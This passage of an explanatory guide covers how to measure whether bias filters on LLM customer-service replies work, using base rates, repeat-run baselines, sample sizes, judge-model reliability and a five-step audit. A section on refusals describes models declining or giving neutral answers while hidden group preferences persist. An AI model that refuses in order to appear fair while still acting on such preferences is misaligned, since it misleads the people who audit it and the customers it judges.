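| All drafts | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |
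| Passed | 440 | 7,344 | 5.7% |
| Blocked | 560 | 1,656 | 25.3% |

By its own count, the filter cut bias from 22% of drafts (the 2,216 it flagged) to zero. The real reduction was from 10% to 5.7%, and three quarters of the replies it blocked were acceptable. In general, the biased share of the replies that pass is:

residual bias = bm / [bm + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

Here b is the share of drafts that are biased, m is the false negative rate and f is the false positive rate. A better detector, the version of DeBERTa with a false negative rate of 7.5% and a false positive rate of 20.3%, would reduce the biased share from 10% of drafts to 1.0% of the replies that pass the filter, although two thirds of the replies it blocked would be acceptable.

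The result also depends on how common bias is. If only 1% of drafts were biased, Llama Guard 3 would lower that to 0.5%, and 97% of the replies it blocked would be acceptable. But false alarms should be rarer on a company's ordinary replies than in the tests that produced these error rates.

Results like these are clearer as shares of all customers. In the table, 4.4% of customers receive a biased reply and 22% receive a fallback message. The 5.7% figure is a share of passed replies only, so it would rise if the filter blocked more acceptable replies, even if the same customers received biased ones.

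Circular scoring also affects filters that write several drafts and keep the one with the best fairness score. Suppose the score is pure noise and the filter chooses from four drafts. The highest score will be, on average, about one standard deviation above the mean, so the company would see its fairness score rise even though the replies were no fairer.

Checking the results with a different guardrail avoids the circularity, but that guardrail may not detect the relevant kind of bias either. *Evaluating Implicit Biases in LLM Reasoning through Logic Grid Puzzles* (2025) describes puzzles designed to reveal implicit bias, in generic, stereotypical and anti-stereotypical versions. Given the puzzles along with a model's solutions, Llama Guard 4 flagged at most 2 of 504 as unsafe, and it labeled those as defamation. A company that used this guardrail to measure bias would find almost none, with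 or without a filter.

### Flips without a change of name

A model's decision can change by chance even when the request stays the same. If a model answers "yes" with probability p, the chance that two runs of the same request give different answers is:

repeat-run flip rate = 2p(1 − p)

The flip rate from a counterfactual test means little without a baseline from repeat runs, because a model's answer can change between runs even when the name stays the same. A model that answers "yes" 95% of the time flips in 9.5% of repeat pairs (2 × 0.95 × 0.05). The calculation multiplies by 2 because either run could be the one that gives the "yes". If the model offers a voucher in 30% of runs, it flips in 42% of repeat pairs.

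Subtracting the rate at which a model's answers change when the same input is rerun can reverse a ranking of models. In the contact-center study by Mayilvaghanan and colleagues, changing a cue flipped 5.4% of Claude 4 Sonnet's answers and 10.9% of DeepSeek-R1's, which makes Claude look about twice as fair. But rerunning the transcripts unchanged flipped 1.3% of Claude's answers and 9.0% of DeepSeek's. Subtracting these baselines leaves about 4.1 percentage points for Claude and 1.9 for DeepSeek, so the cues seem to have influenced DeepSeek less, even though its answers were less consistent overall.

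Baselines also differ between decisions. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites measurements by Bellibatlu and colleagues, who reran unchanged prompts with an AI agent for medical decisions. The agent changed its decision in 2.2% of pairs about moving a patient to intensive care, but in 17.9% of pairs about caution with controlled drugs. A company should therefore measure separate baselines for refunds and vouchers. The overall baseline also varied by model, from 2.5% to 23.7% across six models.

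Harmless paraphrases provide a second baseline. In a test on medical diagnosis, *Compared to What?* found that paraphrasing one sentence flipped nearly as many answers as changing the patient's gender. Without that comparison, the gender result would have looked like bias. This baseline is especially important if a company's test rewrites messages in another dialect.

A flip rate close to the baseline is not evidence of fairness either. *Instability Floors* (2026) shows why for yes-or-no decisions. Suppose a model offers vouchers with probability p under one name and q under another. The two decisions differ with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). The average repeat-run flip rate for the two names is p(1 − p) + q(1 − q). Subtracting the second from the first leaves:

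flip rate − baseline = (p − q)²

If the offer rates are 30% and 24% on every complaint, the flip rate is 39.6% and the baseline is 39.2%. The six-point gap in offer rates raises the flip rate less than half a percentage point above the baseline, a difference that a company would almost certainly miss.

The company can solve this by counting the flips in each direction. In 1,000 pairs with these offer rates, about 228 would give a voucher only under group A's name and 168 only under group B's. If the name had no effect, each number would be about 198, and a split this uneven would occur only about once in 400 tests. The company would therefore have strong evidence of a gap that the flip rate does not show.

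A company can also reduce the randomness. In *Instability Floors*, taking the majority decision from five runs removed 39% of the baseline, with a wide margin of error (18% to 64%). When the randomness setting was zero, three of four models on the researchers' own machines gave the same decision every time, but a model hosted by an outside provider still varied. The pain-management audit started both runs in each pair from the same random seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices, to make chance differences less likely.

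### How many customers a test needs

A small test can easily miss a real gap. Researchers often plan for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a gap of a given size, and a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no gap. If different customers make up the two groups, the number needed in each is approximately:

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

Here, p and q are the rates the company wants to be able to distinguish, and 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. Distinguishing offer rates of 30% and 24% takes about 855 customers per group. Distinguishing 30% and 29% takes about 33,000 per group, because the gap is one sixth as large and the formula divides by the square of the gap.

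Showing that a filter has narrowed a gap is harder still. Suppose the filter raises group B's offer rate from 24% to 27%, narrowing the gap from six points to three. If the company compares separate samples of customers, it needs about 7,000 per group without the filter and another 7,000 per group with it to detect that change. A company that tests a few hundred customers and finds "no significant difference" has learned very little about the filter.

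Testing the same complaint under both names can take far fewer runs. Suppose the name changes 10% of decisions, 8% against group B and 2% in its favor. The gap is still six points, but about 216 complaints are enough because most of the variation between complaints cancels out. Pairing helps much less if the model's decisions are mostly random, as in the example with 228 and 168 flips.

*The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models*, from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, describes two ways to measure bias in hiring. Sonny Tambe and colleagues first used the adverse impact ratio, which divides one group's success rate by another's. They found some disparities, but the estimates were too imprecise for strong conclusions. They then changed only the names and pronouns in application materials and found gaps across 11 models, often of just a few percentage points. The models rated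 women and racial minorities slightly higher than white men, so a test should look for gaps in both directions.

The voucher example shows how imprecise the ratio can be. Offer rates of 24% and 30% give a ratio of 0.8. With 100 customers per group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.3, so the data are consistent with group B getting half as many offers as group A or nearly a third more.

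Testing many groups increases the risk of false alarms. If a company tests all 15 pairs of six ethnic groups at the 5% significance level, it will find at least one "significant" gap more than a third of the time even when none exists. To reduce this risk, it can choose its main comparisons in advance or set a stricter level for each test.

Small samples are also a problem when people read replies to look for stereotypes. If they find none in a random sample of 300, the true rate could still be about 1%, which would be 10,000 biased replies a month for a company that sends a million.

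### Refusals that look like fairness

A test that counts refusals as unbiased gives cautious models better scores. *Conflicted Records* (2026) compared several prompts on 115 questions about age from BBQ, the multiple-choice test of stereotypes. None of the questions contained enough information to answer. With an ordinary prompt, the model chose the stereotyped answer 51.3% of the time. When it reasoned step by step, it chose the stereotyped answer 0% of the time, but it gave the neutral answer to 108 of the 115 questions.

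A warning about stereotypes also reduced stereotyped answers, to 24.4%, but mostly because the model chose a person less often. Neutral answers rose from 30.4% to 65.2%. Among the answers that did choose a person, the stereotyped share fell only from about 74% to 70%.

As with self-debiasing, the extra neutral answers are an improvement only if the model still answers when it is given the facts. A company can check this by including questions whose answers are in the customer's record.

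Refusals can hide bias. In *Silenced Biases*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) asked ten open-weight models to pick which of ten groups was most associated with a role, such as a strong job candidate or a healthcare scammer. The models often refused, one Llama 2 model more than 82% of the time. Many standard tests would treat those refusals as acceptable or even as evidence of fairness. But when the researchers examined the preferences behind the refusals, all ten models favored some groups over others by more than chance could explain. Newer and larger models were not consistently fairer.

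A model should refuse to say which nationality is most likely to commit fraud. A hidden preference does no harm unless it affects what the model does. Himelstein and colleagues suggest that such a preference could affect ordinary conversations, but they did not test this. The risk is more plausible when a model makes decisions. A model that won't say which group is least honest may still have to decide whether a customer's claim about a missing parcel is believable, because the company expects an answer.

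Researchers had a similar worry about word embeddings, the lists of numbers that earlier language software used to represent words. Developers had tried to remove gender bias by making words such as "nurse" equally close to "he" and "she". Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found that this worked on the developers' own measure but left much of the bias in the relationships among the other words. Words with the same gender stereotype still clustered together, so "nurse" could remain near other stereotypically female occupations, and a simple classifier could usually still recover the original bias.

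A reply blocked by a post-generation filter is equivalent to a refusal. If the company counts blocked replies as unbiased, a filter that blocks everything gets a perfect score. Excluding blocked replies from the results is also misleading if the filter blocks replies to one group more often, because the remaining replies don't represent that group's experience.

In *Safer for Whom?*, a study of advice on diet and exercise, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) handled refusals better by leaving them out of the safety score and reporting them separately. They gave three models the same 97 questions, both without a user profile and with each of 16 profiles that varied in race, gender and body size. The safety of the advice differed by race, gender and, most of all, by body size. A company can likewise report bias in the replies customers receive alongside the number of fallback messages for each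 group.

### Standard tests and realistic tasks

Many developers report scores on standard bias tests, which are easy to run and compare. Companies might hope that a filter or model that scores well on them will also do well in customer service. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025) examined whether standard tests of gender and occupation bias, which use single-word outputs, predict bias in three realistic writing tasks: bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users and English-language exercises.

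They adapted three measures to both settings. Two of them are:

neutrality = average of |p(male) − p(female)|

skew = average of p(male) − p(female)

Here p(male) and p(female) are the shares of male and female results for an occupation. If a model makes 90% of nurses female and 90% of mechanics male, its neutrality score is 0.8, which indicates strong bias, but its skew is zero because the two imbalances cancel out. The third measure is how often the results match existing stereotypes.

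The standard scores had no significant correlation with the scores on the realistic tasks. *Bias in Language Models* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, gives an example with three sizes of Llama 2. The middle size was the least biased on all three standard measures, but in only two of the nine combinations of measure and realistic task. Picking one of the three sizes at random would have done about as well, averaging three of the nine.

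The study covers only seven older models and one type of stereotype, so it doesn't prove that standard tests are useless. But results on the realistic tasks didn't match one another either, which is a more serious problem for companies. If bias in bedtime stories doesn't predict bias in language exercises, neither is likely to predict bias in refund decisions, so a company has to test its filter on its own customers' requests.

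### How the test signals identity

Even on the right task, the result can depend on how the test signals a customer's group. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared names, dialect, explicit labels and earlier conversations. Average outcomes for Black and white users were usually about the same when the cue was a name, but often differed when it was dialect or an explicit label. In six of nine comparisons by race, the dialect result pointed in a different direction from the consensus of the cues. A company that tested only names might therefore conclude that its system treats everyone alike, when a dialect test might have shown that it doesn't.

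*ImplicitBBQ* (2026) cites research showing that people don't always associate a name with the group the researcher intended, and that these associations vary by language, culture and period. Its dataset signals identity through characteristics associated with a group instead of names. The pain-management audit used two names per group, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the group from the effect of one unusual name.

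A company should vary the cues that reach its model. For example, if the model receives only a structured record, addresses and purchase histories matter more than dialect.

### How far to trust a judge model

A company will probably need a judge model to label most of its replies, and how well this works varies considerably. In *AccessEval* (2025), a study of disability bias, judge models' scores correlated with human ratings at 0.78 to 0.86. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) found that its judge agreed with people about stereotypes nearly as well as people agreed with each other. Disagreements about longer texts were mostly over borderline cases. Hida and colleagues measured agreement on conversations designed to draw out bias. It was 0.70 between the judge and people and 0.76 among the people, so some of the disagreement reflects the difficulty of the task.

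Other results are less encouraging. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), the correlation with human ratings was 0.56 for how technical an answer was and 0.42 for how helpful it was. Helpfulness is the quality a company would most want to compare between groups. In *BiasTrace* (2026), agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.30 to 0.84 depending on the label, and the researchers dropped two labels that scored even lower. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) found that its judge's scores followed the same overall trend as people's but were more extreme. In answers the judge rated as mild, people tended to see more bias than its scores indicated.

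Language models used as judges can also miss bias. In *Do LLMs Align Human Values Regarding Social Biases?*, Liu and Chu (2025) gave 12 models scenarios that people had labeled as biased. The models called between 3% (DeepSeek-R1) and 33% (Llama 3.1 8B) of them unbiased, and GPT-4o missed about 12%. Because every scenario was biased, a model that called everything biased would have scored perfectly, so models with low error rates may still raise many false alarms on unbiased text.

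In *TriEval* (2026), the judge found no bias in any of four models. Yet Llama 3 and Mistral described male chief executives as confident and decisive, and female ones as empathetic and collaborative. The judge missed this because the descriptions were equally positive and professional.

A judge's mistakes don't always favor the filter. Suppose a judge misses 12% of biased replies and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable ones, whether or not the filter passed them. In the Llama Guard example, it would measure a fall from 13.3% to 9.7%, a reduction of 27%, although the real reduction is 43%. The false alarms stay nearly constant and dilute the improvement. A company that knows the judge's error rates can correct for this:

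true rate = (measured rate − f) / (1 − m − f)

In this formula, m is the judge's false negative rate and f is its false positive rate. A measured rate of 9.7% gives (0.097 − 0.05) / 0.83, or about 5.7%, which matches the example.

The correction fails if the judge tends to miss the same biased replies as the filter. Suppose the judge never flags an acceptable reply, and it detects 90% of the biased replies that the filter blocks but only 40% of those that the filter passes. Measured bias would then fall from 6.8% to 2.3%, a 67% reduction, when the real reduction is 43%. This could happen if the company bought the filter and the judge from the same developer. Liu and Chu found that models from the same family tended to make similar judgments, so a judge from another family is safer. People should also label a sample of passed replies, so that the company can measure the judge's error rate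 on them.

### A test a company could run

A company can avoid most of these problems with a test in five steps:

1. It decides which outcomes matter, such as voucher offers and their value, and the smallest gap it would act on. This determines how many requests it needs.
2. It takes a random sample of real requests and makes versions that differ only in a group cue, with several names per group and, if the model receives customers' own messages, different dialects. It adds harmless paraphrases and repeats some requests unchanged.
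3. It runs every version in a test copy of the system and saves the model's draft and the action it chose. It then applies the filter to the saved draft.
4. People and an unrelated judge model label random samples of passed and blocked drafts, without knowing what the filter decided. For a filter that rewrites replies, they label both versions.
5. It compares biased replies, fallback messages and customer outcomes for each group, with and without the filter, and reports margins of error.

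The third step saves the draft so that any difference between the two conditions comes from the filter rather than from random variation between drafts. A filter that asks the model to correct itself adds some randomness of its own, so the company should run it several times on the same draft.

The results might look like this invented example:

| | Group A, no filter | Group A, filter | Group B, no filter | Group B, filter |
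|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Biased replies received | 40 | 15 | 60 | 20 |
| Acceptable replies blocked | 0 | 25 | 0 | 60 |
| All fallback messages | 0 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| Vouchers offered | 300 | 285 | 240 | 216 |

The filter cut biased replies by 65%, and both groups benefited. But it also blocked 85 acceptable replies, more than twice as many from group B as from group A, and the gap in vouchers between the groups grew from 6.0 to 6.9 points.

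That increase comes from 15 lost vouchers in group A and 24 in group B, a difference that could be due to chance. With the margin of error, the change could be anywhere from a decrease of about 0.3 points to an increase of about 2.1. So the company can't conclude that the filter made the gap worse, but it can rule out that the filter nearly removed it. Separate samples of this size would have left much more uncertainty.

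The UK government's guidance note *LLM Bias* tells organizations to measure bias before and after an intervention, and warns that otherwise they can't know whether they reduce bias or "merely shift it to less visible forms". For high-risk systems, which include customer service chatbots, it requires counterfactual tests, task-specific tests, tests of combined characteristics and evaluation by a diverse group of people. It covers outcomes as well as wording, through measures such as whether groups get favorable results at the same rate.

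Beyond the five steps, the guidance requires continuous monitoring after launch. A one-time test can't detect bias that appears when the company updates its model or attracts different customers. To tell normal variation from a real shift, the guidance recommends control charts, which plot a measure over time against its expected range.

The guidance recommends automatically blocking the release of any system that exceeds a bias threshold, but it does not mention repeat runs or sample sizes. If the measure is a flip rate with no baseline, this rule could block a model that is merely inconsistent and allow one that consistently favors one group by a few points. The guidance also states that reducing bias can make replies less helpful, but it does not recommend counting the acceptable replies that a filter blocks.

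The guidance also does not require the judge to be independent of the filter. It recommends classifiers for blocking biased replies and for monitoring live traffic, but does not specify that they should be different. A company could follow this advice by using a single classifier for both, and its monitoring would show no bias from the first day. To prevent this, it could have the human evaluators read a random sample of the replies the filter passed.
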